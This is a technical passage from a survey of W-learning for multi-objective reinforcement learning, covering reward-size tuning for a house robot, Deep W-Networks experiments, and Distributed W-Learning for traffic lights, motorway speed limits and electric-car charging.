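Humphrys's genetic search for the house robot's reward sizes started with 60 random combinations and bred new ones from them for 30 generations. For each combination, the robot multiplied its stored Q-values by the new sizes, reran the competition where the method needed it, and then received a score in the simulated house. Humphrys reports the sizes found for W-learning on partial states, first with the faulty score that gave 1 point for arriving at the plug and then with the corrected score. Humphrys also gives the sizes found for the largest-value rule with the corrected score:

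| Learner's job | W-learning, faulty score | W-learning, corrected score | Largest-value rule, corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up dirt | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Recharge | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Stay in open space | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Follow walls | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Identify people | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Watch strangers | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Avoid family | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
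| Put out fires | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The reward sizes are not proportional to the points in the overall score. Putting out a fire earns five times as many points as picking up dirt, yet the middle column gives the fire learner a smaller reward than the dirt learner. The search selects rewards by their effect on which learner wins in which states, and a learner's losses also depend on distance, walls and the other learners' actions.

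Recharging received a reward of only 0.01 under W-learning. With the plug one move away, a one-step delay would reduce this learner's discounted reward by about 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, so it could win only where every other learner would lose almost nothing if its own action were not chosen. A low-priority objective can in principle be met this way, but, as noted earlier, the open-space learner did the recharging learner's job. A reward of 0.01 for recharging would therefore be a poor choice for a robot without an open-space learner.

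The 0.01 may also just be the smallest size the search allowed. Humphrys coded the sizes in chromosomes of length 4 and called the search coarse. Four binary digits allow 16 values, and every size in the table fits an even scale of 16 values from 0.01 to 1. Eight learners then have about 4.3 billion possible combinations of sizes, and the search can have tried only around 1,800 of them, so small differences between the columns are probably accidental.

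The effect of constants plausibly explains the largest differences between the two rules. A steady reward of 0.67 would let the family learner dominate under the largest-value rule. The search found 0.08 for that rule, which gives the learner Q-values of only about 0.2. The stranger learner also collects its reward repeatedly while a stranger is in view, and that reward fell from 0.60 to 0.14. A designer who changes the arbitration rule should therefore expect to set all the reward sizes again.

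The first column shows the rewards for the robot that kept jumping in and out of the plug. Its recharging reward was only 0.34, lower than five of the other seven, yet the recharging learner dominated its behaviour. Humphrys remarks that one might not expect this from the rewards, so checking their sizes would not have exposed the problem.

The faulty score explains the behaviour. The robot could earn 50 points per 100 steps by arriving at the plug on every second step. It averaged 29.590 because it could not ignore fires completely. An unattended fire soon becomes large and then loses the robot 0.6 points per step, or 60 per 100 steps, which is more than it could earn from the plug. With the reward for the plug cut to 0.1 points, the same behaviour earns at most 5 points per 100 steps, and the search found robots that did their other jobs instead.

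### Do separately written rewards have a common scale?

This tuning requires one designer who can adjust every learner's rewards. If two programmers write their learners independently, one might use rewards between 0 and 1 and the other rewards between 0 and 100. Each set of rewards works well alone, but comparing a loss of 0.8 with a loss of 40 doesn't show which objective matters more.

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argue that this is a problem of principle. As Simpkins and Isbell summarise the result, no arbitration rule can have all five desirable properties when the agent has at least three actions. The rule should work with any set of learners and choose any action that all of them prefer. Its choice between two actions should not depend on whether a third is available. Multiplying one learner's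 Q-values by a constant should not change the result, and no learner should always get its way.

The result follows from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. If a rule may not compare the sizes of different learners' losses, it has to rely on how each learner ranks the actions, and the majority's preferences can then form a cycle. Suppose learner A ranks the actions a, b, c, while B ranks them b, c, a and C ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three learners prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so whichever action the agent chooses, a majority prefers another.

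W-learning, the summed-values rule and the largest-value rule avoid this circle by comparing sizes, which means giving up the fourth property. The result shows that someone has to set the scales, or the designer has to give up one of the other properties. It doesn't show that these three methods fail when the scales are set sensibly.

Two experiments, both with summed values, show what happens otherwise. Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the rewards of their rabbit's wolf learner by 10. Before the change, the food learner's two rewards differed by 1.1, as did the wolf learner's, so a meal and an escape counted equally. Afterwards, one escape counted as much as ten meals, and the rabbit's performance settled at a clearly lower level. Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the opposite mismatch. When the food rewards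 were much larger than the predator learner's, the rabbit gave the predator too little attention and died quickly.

Neither experiment tested W-learning, but it has no protection against such mismatches because its losses grow in proportion to the rewards. If the wolf learner's rewards are multiplied by ten, its losses are too, and it wins in every state where its original loss was more than a tenth of the food learner's.

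To define a common scale, Gupta and colleagues tried many combinations of reward sizes and called a combination comparable if the summed-values agent did about as well with it as a single learner trained on the overall reward. By this definition, the only way to tell whether rewards are comparable is to test them against an overall standard of success.

Sometimes no fixed reward scale is good enough. In the rabbit's world one setting worked well, because the predator learner values all the actions that avoid immediate death equally, and the food learner only has to choose among those. But in the Atari game Qbert, the summed-values agent failed to learn a good policy even with rewards from the comparable set. Gupta and colleagues believe this is because each learner's importance changes from state to state.

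Humphrys had rejected the demand for scale-free arbitration in his thesis, before Bhat and colleagues published their result. He considered dividing each learner's losses by the standard deviation of its Q-values, which would cancel any difference in units. But the learners would still be unequal, and the designer could no longer change a learner's influence by multiplying its rewards. He did not think a common scale was a great burden, since the designer has to balance the rewards against one another anyway to get a good robot.

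This works well for one designer with a complete robot, but poorly for programmers who want to reuse learners without inspecting or changing their internals. Two other methods suit those programmers better. A controller can learn from an overall reward which learner to follow, or normalised votes can give every learner the same total influence. Both methods still require a judgement about how much each objective should count. The first builds that judgement into the overall reward, and the second makes it by convention.

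### Setting and checking the weights

A designer can keep this judgement visible by separating the learners' training from the choice of weights:

1. Train each learner with a reward of 1 for its event and 0 otherwise, or 0 and −1 for something to avoid. Store these Q-values and apply the reward weights by multiplication. If a learner needs three or more reward values, fix their ratios before training.

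2. Choose the first weights by comparing single events, such as five pieces of dirt for one fire. Allow for rewards that arrive on every step, because they add up. If the task can end early, check whether any learner gains by ending it or putting off the end.

3. List situations in which the objectives conflict, including rare ones, and decide what the agent should do in each. Then calculate the losses. If the robot in the wet-floor example should take the short cut only when the work learner would lose 8, w has to lie between 5 and 8. If no weight gives the right action in every situation, the learners probably need different rewards or more informative readings, and further tuning won't help.

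4. Change one weight at a time and rerun the competition. Humphrys suggests slowly raising the reward of a learner that has no influence until it wins the one or two states that are crucial to it. Beyond that point it wins more and more states, and eventually it dominates the agent. Record the result for each objective, the leader in each listed situation and how often the agent takes each action, because a single overall score can hide the loss of a rare but important one.

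5. Test weights on both sides of the apparent best. *Accelerated Multi-objective Task Learning using Modified Q-learning Algorithm* (2024) varied the weight on the distance that a Q-learning agent travels. On a 3 × 3 grid, the total distance fell from 15.45 with no weight to 15.08 at a weight of 0.10, then rose to 21.88 at 0.24. On a 4 × 4 grid, the lowest total came at 0.08, and at 0.12 the distance was already well above its level with no weight at all. A weight that is nearly ideal in one world can therefore be too heavy in a slightly larger one.

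6. Watch the agents with the highest scores, since an unexpectedly good score may come from something like the plug trick. Test the final weights in situations that played no part in choosing them.

7. Keep a list of the actions that the agent has stopped taking, and the reason for each. When the world changes, try those actions again in a safe setting and update both the Q-values and the W-values.

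## W-learning with neural networks

Tables work for the house robot because none of its learners distinguishes more than 30 states. They fail when a learner needs much more information, mainly because it can't get enough experience to fill them in. Humphrys's single learner would have needed a Q-table with 10.8 million entries, but it trained on 140,000 steps. Even if it had never repeated a state-action pair, it would have filled in only 1.3 per cent of the table. Memory is a smaller problem, since the table would have taken up about 40 megabytes, which is trivial now.

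Tables work far less well when the state comes from camera images or continuous readings. A black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰. If the state is a car's exact position and speed, the agent may never meet the same state twice. Most of the table would keep its starting values, because an experience in one state doesn't update the entries for other states.

A neural network calculates its output from the state using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters slightly so that the output for a given state moves towards a target. The outputs for similar states move too, because the parameters affect them in similar ways. The network can therefore estimate values for states that the agent has never visited.

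### Why the leader's value drifts

This sharing conflicts with the rule that the leader keeps its W-value while the others try to catch up. Suppose the fire learner's W-values come from a network that multiplies each of two inputs by its own parameter and adds the results. The inputs are (1, 0) in the kitchen and (0.8, 0.6) in the hall. With parameters of 0.5 and 0, the W-value is 0.5 in the kitchen and 0.4 in the hall. The fire learner leads in the kitchen, where the dirt learner's W-value is 0.3.

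Now suppose the fire learner's loss in the hall turns out to be only 0.1. The smallest change that corrects the hall's value gives parameters of 0.26 and −0.18. The W-value in the kitchen is now 0.26, so the dirt learner takes the lead there, although nothing has happened in the kitchen.

The agent can recover from this mistake. Once the fire learner stops leading in the kitchen, it collects new samples of its loss there and its W-value rises again. If training elsewhere instead pushes a leader's W-value too high, the error is harder to fix, because the leader keeps control and collects no samples that could correct it.

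Humphrys saw these difficulties in 1996. Starting all the W-values below zero doesn't help, because an untrained network's outputs fluctuate, and a network loses the leader's value if it isn't trained on it for a while. He considered clamping that value, but the agent would have to record what each clamped value should be, and with many states that record would become another large table. His workaround, described earlier, was to let random learners lead and train the networks on the recorded losses afterwards.

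### How Deep W-Networks are built

Hribar and colleagues released Deep W-Networks (DWN) as a preprint in November 2022 and published it in 2023. DWN goes back to learning the losses while the learners compete. Each objective has a Q-network, which gives a value for every action, and a W-network, which gives one W-value for the state.

Both kinds of network use the training methods of the deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning from 2013. The agent stores its experiences in a replay memory and trains on batches drawn from it, so it can learn from the same step many times. It also keeps a slowly changing copy of each network, called the target network, to calculate the values of new states. Without that copy, each update would shift the target that the network is trained to match. In DWN, the copy's weights move 0.1 per cent of the way towards the current network's weights at each update.

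One step of DWN runs as follows:

1. Every learner proposes its preferred action or, with probability ε_Q, a random action.
2. The agent follows the learner with the highest W-value or, with probability ε_W, a learner picked at random.
3. Every learner records the old state, the action taken, its own reward and the new state in its Q-memory.
4. Every learner except the one that the agent followed also records the experience in a separate W-memory.
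5. The agent trains the Q-networks and W-networks on batches from their memories, updates the target networks and reduces ε_Q and ε_W.

DWN uses its separate memories to adapt the rule about the leader. The leader adds nothing to its W-memory, but in the pseudocode its W-network still trains on losses the leader recorded earlier. This rehearsal counters the forgetting that worried Humphrys. The leader's W-value can still change, though, and the old losses may date from when other learners led.

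Random choices between learners provide the missing samples. In the mountain car experiment described below, ε_W never fell below 0.1. With three learners, a leader therefore lost control on about 7 per cent of steps, and its W-value could be corrected if it was too high.

DWN also delays the W-training, but only briefly. Training needs at least one full batch, which was 1,024 experiences in the first experiments. The Q-memory gains an experience on every step, while the W-memory gains one only when the agent follows another learner. With three learners taking turns at random, the W-memory needs about 1,536 steps to fill a batch. This gives the Q-networks a head start of roughly 500 steps, compared with the 300,000 steps Humphrys gave his Q-tables before any competition began.

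The slow decline of ε_W offers more protection. With the mountain car settings, ε_Q falls from 0.95 to 0.1 in about 450 reductions, while ε_W needs about 4,600 to fall from 0.99 to 0.1. The choice of leader therefore stays largely random long after the learners have begun to propose their preferred actions.

The replay method can distort the W-values, however. DWN draws experiences with larger errors more often, with probability

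P(i) = p_i^ζ / Σ_k p_k^ζ

where p_i is the size of the error when the agent last used experience i. With DWN's setting of ζ = 0.6, an experience with ten times the error comes up about four times as often. The agent gives frequently drawn experiences less weight in training to compensate, but the listed setting for this correction is 0.4, where 1 would cancel the effect fully.

A W-value should be an average loss, and this uneven sampling shifts the average. The earlier learner that loses 2 on one visit in 20 and nothing on the others has a true average loss of 0.1, but at these settings its W-value would settle at about 0.21. It would then lead over a learner with a steady loss of 0.15, which should have led instead. Sampling the W-memory evenly would remove this bias but might slow learning.

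The design also needs many networks. Each objective requires four, including target networks, so an agent with three objectives trains or updates twelve, compared with two for an ordinary DQN. But the learners can use different readings, because each has its own memories.

### Which action belongs in the update

The formula printed for the W-values differs from Humphrys's in one letter. His loss sample starts from Q_i(x,a_i), the value of learner i's own preferred action. Hribar and colleagues print

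Q(x,a_j) − ( r_i + γ max_b Q(y,b) )

and define a_j as the action of the learner that the agent followed. Their formula also leaves out the index on Q, but only learner i's own Q-values would make sense there.

If a_j is meant literally, the formula no longer measures a loss, because Q-learning trains Q_i(x,a_j) towards the amount in the brackets. Once the Q-values are accurate, the difference averages zero, no matter how much the learner loses.

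In the earlier example of the dirt learner one move from dirt, the amount in the brackets was 0.36 and Humphrys's sample was 0.64. An accurate Q-value for the action taken is also 0.36, so the printed sample is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0.

Before the Q-values are accurate, the printed sample measures their error. If the dirt learner's estimate for the action taken were 0.50, the sample would be 0.14, and if it were 0.20, the sample would be −0.16. The agent would tend to follow the learner that most overestimates the value of other learners' actions, regardless of how much that learner stands to lose.

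Unlike the original, the printed version requires the learner's Q-value for the leader's action, so it would not work for a learner that has never evaluated spraying water.

The a_j may be only a slip in the notation. The preprint's introduction describes W-learning as finding out how much each learner has at stake in its own suggestion, which matches Humphrys's formula, but the pseudocode for W-training refers to the printed formula. The stored experiences contain only the action taken, which fits both versions because the agent can recalculate a learner's preferred action from its Q-network.

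*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic, 2024) repeats the formula with a_j, which may be a slip. The README for the code by Hribar and colleagues describes the two networks and names the scripts for each experiment, but gives no formula. It is therefore unclear which version of the formula produced the results, and anyone who builds on DWN should check which Q-value the training script uses.

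A simple test can also expose the problem. Once the Q-networks have settled, in a state where the learners clearly disagree, a losing learner's W-value should be similar to the gap between its Q-values for its own action and the leader's. If the gap is large and the W-value is close to zero, the agent is using the wrong action.

### Mountain car

The first experiment used a car stuck in a valley. Its engine was too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it had to roll back and forth to build up speed. The agent observed the car's position and speed and could accelerate forwards, accelerate backwards or do nothing. One learner received a penalty for every step, another for accelerating backwards and a third for accelerating forwards. An episode ended when the car reached the top or after 2,000 steps.

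DWN needed about as many steps to reach the top as a DQN trained on the sum of the three rewards, and its results were slightly more stable. The learner with the penalty for accelerating backwards chose the action on about 75 per cent of steps. In principle, the car can still reach the top by accelerating forwards and coasting back to gain speed.

Hribar and colleagues also trained a separate DQN on each reward. The one with the time penalty learned to reach the top, but those with an acceleration penalty almost always failed. They can avoid their penalties by doing nothing, like the single agent described earlier that kept choosing the null action when time had no weight.

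The preprint also mentions a reward of 100 for reaching the top, which explains the gap of 100 between what the backward-acceleration learner collected inside DWN and alone. A learner that never reaches the top alone cannot discover this reward. Inside DWN, it can learn about the reward from steps that another learner chose, which is a benefit of shared experience.

Hribar and colleagues conclude that each learner achieved its best performance within DWN, because it collected almost the same rewards as it did alone. This is encouraging, but the objectives may not have conflicted much in this task, since the agent could meet all of them almost fully.

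### Deep sea treasure

In the second experiment, a submarine on a grid searched for treasure chests, with images as its input. Deeper chests were further away and worth more, with values from 1 to 124. Finding a chest ended the episode. One learner received the value of the chest as its reward, and the other received −1 for every step.

A DQN trained only on time went for the first available chest. One trained only on treasure collected the most treasure of all the systems but never learned to reach the two best chests, worth 74 and 124. The cause was probably too little exploration or training, rather than the discount factor of 0.9. Discounting makes distant chests less attractive, but the chest worth 124 would still be a better target than one worth 60 that was six steps nearer.

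The main baseline, a DQN trained on the sum of the two rewards, ended up midway between the DQNs trained on each reward alone. DWN trained from scratch ended up between the baseline and the time-only DQN, so it collected less treasure than the baseline. After 5,000 episodes, DWN was close to the Pareto front, but the baseline had reached it.

This is surprising, because the reward sizes heavily favour the treasure learner. If the nearest chest is one step away and the agent moves in the opposite direction, reaching the chest takes three steps instead of one. The time learner's discounted penalties rise from 1 to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so it loses 1.71. It loses less when the nearest chest is further away. A chest worth 124 that is 20 steps away has a discounted value of 124 × 0.9¹⁹ = 16.8, so the treasure learner loses 15.8 if the agent ends the episode at a chest worth 1 instead.

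With accurate Q-values, W-learning should therefore have let the treasure learner prevent such an early finish. A plausible explanation is that the treasure learner's Q-values were far too low. The time learner's task is easy, and every time it led the agent to a nearby chest, the episode ended before the treasure learner could find anything better. The update rule as printed could also explain the result, since it would leave both W-values close to zero and make the choice of leader nearly arbitrary.

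Hribar and colleagues then trained the two Q-networks separately for 2,500 episodes and inside DWN for another 2,500. This agent reached a high-value chest on the Pareto front, which supports Humphrys's advice to learn the Q-values before the competition starts. The result is also weak evidence that the code uses the right formula, because an agent with an arbitrary leader would often stop at a minor chest. But small lasting errors in the Q-networks could have favoured the treasure learner by accident.

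The comparison was also not quite equal. If each learner had its own 2,500 episodes at the start, the pre-trained agent used 7,500 in total, while the others used 5,000. Hribar and colleagues average their results over groups of episodes and report no repeated training runs, so readers can't judge how much luck affected the results.

According to the abstract, DWN outperforms the DQN baseline and can find the Pareto front in both environments. The first claim is too strong. DWN roughly matched the baseline in the mountain car and did worse in the deep sea when trained from scratch. With pre-training, it collected more treasure than the baseline but took longer. Both results were on the Pareto front, so neither dominated the other, and DWN's is better only if the extra treasure matters more than the extra time.

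The phrase "find the Pareto front" in the second claim is imprecise. In the deep sea environment, the pre-trained agent reached only one point on the front. Because DWN is a single-policy method, it would need other reward settings to reach the rest.

### A web server with 42 configurations

Rosero and colleagues applied DWN, previously used in games, to a web server that can swap its own software components while it runs. Every three seconds, the agent chose one of 42 configurations, trying to keep both the response time and the configuration's cost low. The response times were measured, but the researchers generated the costs at random and added cases by hand in which the low-cost configurations were slow.

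They compared DWN with a DQN trained on the sum of the two rewards and with an ε-greedy algorithm, which almost always picks the configuration with the best record so far. The results are averages for the last 100 steps over eight runs, and lower values are better. The last column adds the two averages:

| System | Response time | Cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWN | 0.236 ± 0.120 | 0.168 ± 0.142 | 0.404 |
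| DQN with summed reward | 0.248 ± 0.041 | 0.139 ± 0.019 | 0.387 |
| ε-greedy | 0.252 ± 0.055 | 0.119 ± 0.000 | 0.371 |

DWN had the lowest average response time and the highest average cost. Its response time was 0.012 lower than the DQN's, a tenth of the uncertainty of 0.120. The difference in cost, 0.029, was also well within the uncertainty. Rosero and colleagues warn about this and attribute the large deviations to DWN's tendency to alternate between configurations.

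DWN has the worst sum of response time and cost when the two are weighted equally. That measure favours the other two systems, which trained on a summed reward, though not exactly this sum. The researchers counted any response time or cost above 0.5 as 2 to stop the agent from sacrificing one objective, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the comparison.

They nevertheless argue that DWN found a better trade-off than the DQN, because it gained more speed over the ε-greedy algorithm for each percentage point of extra cost. In absolute terms, DWN saved 0.016 in response time over that algorithm and added 0.049 in cost, which is worthwhile only if a unit of response time is valued about three times as much as a unit of cost. The DQN did worse, adding more than four units of cost for each unit of response time saved. Someone who values response time and cost equally would choose the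 ε-greedy algorithm over both DWN and the DQN.

The alternation also shows a weakness of choosing only between proposed actions. The time learner alone achieved a response time of 0.214, and the cost learner alone 0.274. The server would average DWN's 0.236 if the time learner chose about 63 per cent of the configurations. A single configuration that is fairly fast and fairly cheap might serve both objectives better than switching between a fast one and a cheap one, but DWN can choose it only if one of the learners prefers it.

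The server may not have been a good test of arbitration. The ε-greedy algorithm stuck to one configuration after about 70 steps and still did as well as the networks, which suggests that the best choice hardly changed. W-learning is meant for agents whose objectives matter more in some states than in others, so a server with sudden peaks in traffic would be a better test.

The abstract is more careful than the earlier preprint's. It reports that DWN performs similarly to the other systems and better on some metrics. The averages support this if one ignores the uncertainty. The abstract also claims that DWN avoids the problems of combining objectives into one function. DWN does not add the rewards, but it still compares losses between learners, so the scale of each reward matters as much as before.

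### Are the W-networks necessary?

In all three experiments, the learners chose from the same actions. The agent could therefore have looked up each loss in the Q-networks, as in Negotiated W-learning, or applied the pure rule, choosing the action with the smallest worst loss from all the actions. On the web server, the pure rule would need 84 Q-values, 42 from each network, and could choose compromise configurations.

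This simpler agent would need no W-networks, no W-memories and no random choice of leaders to keep the W-values up to date. It would also avoid the problems of the drifting leader and the disputed formula. Errors in the Q-networks would still affect it, particularly for actions the agent has rarely tried, but DWN depends on the same networks. Neither Hribar and colleagues nor Rosero and colleagues included the simpler agent in their comparisons, so their results don't show that learning the losses separately adds anything.

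The W-networks would have a clearer purpose if the learners had different actions, or if a learner couldn't tell from its own readings which action the leader will take. DWN's separate memories allow each learner to have different readings, and the preprint suggests giving a mountain car learner only the car's speed. In the experiments, however, all learners received the same state.

More recent work uses DWN mainly as a baseline. In 2026, Shabadi and Mallik compared their bidding system with it in two Atari games and the cat shelter. In their version of DWN, the learner with the highest W-value keeps control for a fixed number of steps before the agent chooses again. This reduces switching but fits poorly with a W-value that measures the loss from giving up control for a single step.

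*Multi-objective optimization in reinforcement learning*, an undated project description from Trinity College Dublin, proposes to compare DWN with other multi-objective methods in several environments from MO-Gymnasium, a standard collection of multi-objective tasks. The original experiments compared DWN only with single-objective methods, which received either one reward or a sum of rewards.

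## W-learning across several cooperating agents

W-learning can choose between a traffic light's objectives, such as short queues for cars and quick passage for buses. But junctions in a network also affect each other. If one junction clears its cars too slowly, its queue grows back along the road and blocks the junction before it, where a green light then lets nobody through. The earlier junction may have caused this by sending too many cars, but its rewards reflect the damage only once the queue reaches it.

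A single controller for the whole network would take every effect into account, but even with only two settings for each of 62 lights, it would have to choose among about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. Dusparic and Cahill (2009) instead keep a separate agent at each junction. Their method, Distributed W-Learning (DWL), gives each agent extra learners for its neighbours' objectives.

### Learning what a neighbour loses

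Each agent has local learners for its own objectives and remote learners, one for each objective of each immediate neighbour. A remote learner uses the neighbour's states and rewards but the agent's own actions:

Q(x_j,a_i) ← (1 − α) Q(x_j,a_i) + α [ r_j + γ max_b Q(y_j,b) ]

Here x_j and y_j are neighbour j's old and new states, r_j is the neighbour's reward, and a_i is the action that agent i took. The maximum runs over agent i's own actions b. The resulting Q-values estimate how agent i's actions affect the neighbour. Agent i also learns a W-value from the same information, using the usual update. This W-value estimates the loss to the neighbour's objective when agent i takes an action other than the best one for that objective.

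This works even if the junctions have different layouts, because a remote learner doesn't need the neighbour's actions. One agent couldn't use another's Q-table, since the third light setting at one junction may have no equivalent at the next. The two agents can also have different objectives. For example, an agent at a junction with no bus route can still learn to help the buses at the next one.

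The agent then compares all the W-values, after multiplying the remote ones by a cooperation coefficient C between 0 and 1:

W_win = max( W_il , C × W_ijk )

W_il is the W-value of agent i's own objective l, and W_ijk is the W-value that agent i has learned for objective k of neighbour j. The agent carries out the action of the learner with the highest result. With C = 0 it ignores its neighbours and uses ordinary W-learning, and with C = 1 a neighbour's loss counts as much as its own. Inactive objectives, such as bus priority when no bus is near, have a W-value of 0.

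### Two junctions

Suppose a main road runs from junction West to junction East. West can give a green light to the main road, which sends cars to East, or to a side street, whose cars turn off before reaching East. West's longest queue is on the main road, so West's own car learner prefers that road, with a W-value of 4. East is nearly full, so West's remote learner for East's cars prefers the side street, with a W-value of 10.

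| C | West's own W-value | East's W-value × C | Green light for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | main road |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 | main road |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | side street |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | side street |

The choice changes at C = 0.4. With C = 0.2, West would hold back its cars only if East's loss were more than five times its own.

If all the W-values were accurate and on the same scale, any coefficient below 1 would be hard to justify. At C = 0.2, West avoids a loss of 4 by causing a loss of 10. But one reason to discount the remote values is that East has its own light and may be able to clear the queue without help. Another is that remote learners can easily outnumber local ones. If a junction and its four neighbours have two objectives each, the junction has two local learners and eight remote ones. The highest of eight uncertain estimates is likely to be too high, so at C = 1 the neighbours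 would probably win too often.

### What the agents have to communicate

Before learning starts, each agent sends its neighbours a description of the possible states for each of its objectives. It then sends them the current state and latest reward for each objective at every step. The junction with four neighbours would receive eight states and eight rewards per step.

Agents send each other their states and rewards, not Q-values, W-values or proposed actions. West uses East's states and rewards to work out how much East would lose, and has to trust that East reports them correctly. *Using Distributed W-Learning for Multi-Policy Optimization in Decentralized Autonomic Systems* (Dusparic and Cahill, 2009), a short poster paper, describes actions that neighbours suggest, but in the full algorithm these proposals come from the agent's own remote learners.

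Each agent communicates only with its immediate neighbours, so the number of messages per agent stays roughly constant as the network grows. But West has no learner for a junction two steps away, even though traffic from West may eventually cause a queue there.

### Traffic lights in a simulated Dublin

Dusparic and Cahill tested DWL in a traffic simulator with a map of inner-city Dublin. The map has 270 junctions, 62 of them with traffic lights. Over 12 simulated hours, about 35,000 vehicles entered at low load and 60,000 at high load, and 5 per cent of them were buses.

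All 62 agents had a general traffic objective, which gave a reward of 100 whenever congestion was lower than at the previous step. The 46 agents on bus routes also had a bus objective, which gave a reward of 120 when no bus was waiting. The agents learned Q-values for 750 simulated minutes, then Q-values and W-values together for another 750. A test of the same length followed.

There were two conventional baselines. One gave each light setting 20 seconds in turn. The other also went through all the settings but adjusted their length to how busy the junction had been. The table gives the average waiting time under DWL with both objectives, as a percentage of the waiting time under each alternative:

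| Alternative | Cars, low load | Cars, high load | Buses, low load | Buses, high load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 20-second turns | 24% | 23% | 18% | 30% |
| Adjusted turns | 17% | 22% | 13% | 24% |
| Best DWL system with one objective | 88% | 78% | 22% | 40% |
| Both objectives, no cooperation | 38% | 72% | 32% | 74% |

The last row is the direct test of cooperation, because only C differs. At high load, cars under DWL waited 22 per cent as long as with adjusted turns, and 72 per cent as long as without cooperation. W-learning without cooperation must therefore have cut the wait to about 31 per cent of that with adjusted turns (0.22 / 0.72), so cooperation added the smaller part of the gain. At low load, the same calculation gives about 45 per cent without cooperation and 17 per cent with it.

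One of the low-load figures for cars doesn't fit the others. DWL with only the general traffic objective reduced the wait to 30 per cent of that with adjusted turns, and adding the bus objective reduced it to 17 per cent. By these figures, the wait with both objectives was 57 per cent of the single-objective wait, but the reported figure is 88 per cent. The equivalent figures for high load agree.

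The large gains over the conventional baselines are less informative, because some of the advantage probably comes from the learning agents' freedom to choose a light setting at each step. Both baselines had to go through every setting in turn, even if nobody was waiting.

When the traffic-light agents had only the bus objective, the buses did badly because cars made up nearly all the traffic and filled the roads that the buses needed. This is a good reason to give the agents both objectives, but it also makes the bus-only system a weak baseline.

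The best cooperation coefficient, C, was 0.2 at low load and 0.5 at high load. Full cooperation was worse than every other setting except no cooperation. Dusparic and Cahill suggest that at low load a junction's next action often makes almost no difference to its own traffic, so a neighbour's W-value can win even when heavily discounted, while at high load the junction's own W-values are rarely near zero, so a neighbour's W-value needs a larger coefficient to win when the action matters to that neighbour. A city whose traffic varies over the day might therefore need to vary C.

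### Speed limits on a simulated motorway

Lowering the speed limit ahead of a motorway bottleneck can slow the arrival of cars and keep a jam from growing. *Spatial-Temporal Traffic Flow Control on Motorways Using Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kušić, Ivanjko and colleagues, 2021) uses DWL to set both the speed limits and the zones where they apply. Four agents control consecutive stretches of road before a busy slip road. Every 150 seconds, each agent chooses one of eight combinations of speed limit and zone.

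Each agent had one objective to keep traffic fast when the road was clear and another to reduce the time vehicles spent in the next section downstream. Each of the two agents at the ends had one neighbour and so needed four learners, while each of the two in the middle had two neighbours and needed six. Each learner's table had 4,608 states and eight actions. Adding more agents to the line would not have made these tables larger.

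The experiments simulated individual vehicles in SUMO, using synthetic traffic that was not calibrated to a real road. The baselines were no control, a simple controller that responds to traffic density, and ordinary W-learning. The last two used fixed zones.

With medium traffic, four DWL agents reduced the total time that vehicles spent on the road from 455.2 vehicle-hours without control to 427.2 (6.2 per cent). With heavy traffic, they reduced it from 524.8 to 501.0 (4.5 per cent). Both results used C = 0.25. A version with two agents did slightly better on congestion near the bottleneck. With medium traffic and C = 1, it raised the average speed there from 73.3 to 85.8 km/h. The best coefficient therefore depended on the measure used.

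DWL also beat both controllers with fixed zones, but the DWL agents could both cooperate and move their zones, so this comparison doesn't show how much each ability contributed. The researchers had chosen the fixed zones for medium traffic, which put those controllers at a further disadvantage in heavy traffic.

Using the same coefficient for every agent also caused a problem on the motorway. The two agents furthest from the bottleneck usually had clear road around them, so high speed limits suited their own objectives. With a small C, they did too little to help the agents downstream. Kušić and colleagues suggest, but did not test, raising C with distance from the bottleneck or calculating it from the W-values and how settled each learner's choices are.

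### Charging electric cars

*Maximizing Renewable Energy Use with Decentralized Residential Demand Response* (Dusparic, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) applied DWL to homes that each had an electric car. Each car's agent had three objectives: to keep the neighbourhood's total load below a limit that rose and fell with the supply of wind power, to charge the battery to at least 60 per cent, and to charge when other household demand was low. The simulations used household demand recorded in Irish smart-meter trials and the pattern of real wind generation, scaled down to the neighbourhood's size.

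One set of simulations had 9 homes and the other had 90, and each agent cooperated with eight neighbours. The only baseline was greedy charging, in which every car charged from the time it came home until it was full. When the wind dropped during the evening peak, DWL cut electricity use in that period by 35 per cent with 9 homes. With 90 homes, it moved about 20–25 per cent of use to windier off-peak hours. When the wind rose during the peak instead, the agents used some of the wind power and left the rest of the charging for the night.

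The agents learned to wait, but these results don't show that they needed remote learners to do so, because the simulations included no run with C = 0. All the agents received a penalty when the neighbourhood exceeded its limit, so even an agent that ignored its neighbours had a reason to avoid charging at the same time as everyone else. An earlier paper by Dusparic, Harris and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Residential Demand Response Based on Load Forecasting*, reported a cut in peak use of about 25 per cent in a simulation of nine homes without cooperation. That system had different objectives, so the gap between 25 and 35 per cent doesn't measure the value of cooperation.

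Dusparic and colleagues also say DWL is good for privacy, because homes share only non-identifying information such as rewards. But the algorithm also needs the neighbours' states. The state of a battery objective would presumably show how full the car's battery is, which could tell a neighbour something about the owner's habits.

In *Residential demand response*, Dusparic, Taylor and colleagues (2017) later compared DWL with stronger baselines. They tested it and three other methods on 90 simulated cars, alongside an optimal schedule from a central planner. All four methods filled the overnight dip in demand, but most also charged the cars more than necessary during the evening peak. The researchers then moved household demand two hours later and raised it by 15 per cent. The DWL agents still followed the charging pattern they had learned, which prolonged the peak and left some of the later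 low-demand period unused. An evolutionary algorithm performed well, but it had received a new forecast and could recalculate the whole schedule.

### When neighbours learn at the same time

A remote learner treats the neighbour's behaviour as part of the environment. While the neighbour is still learning, that environment keeps changing, so the values the remote learner estimates can be out of date by the time they settle.

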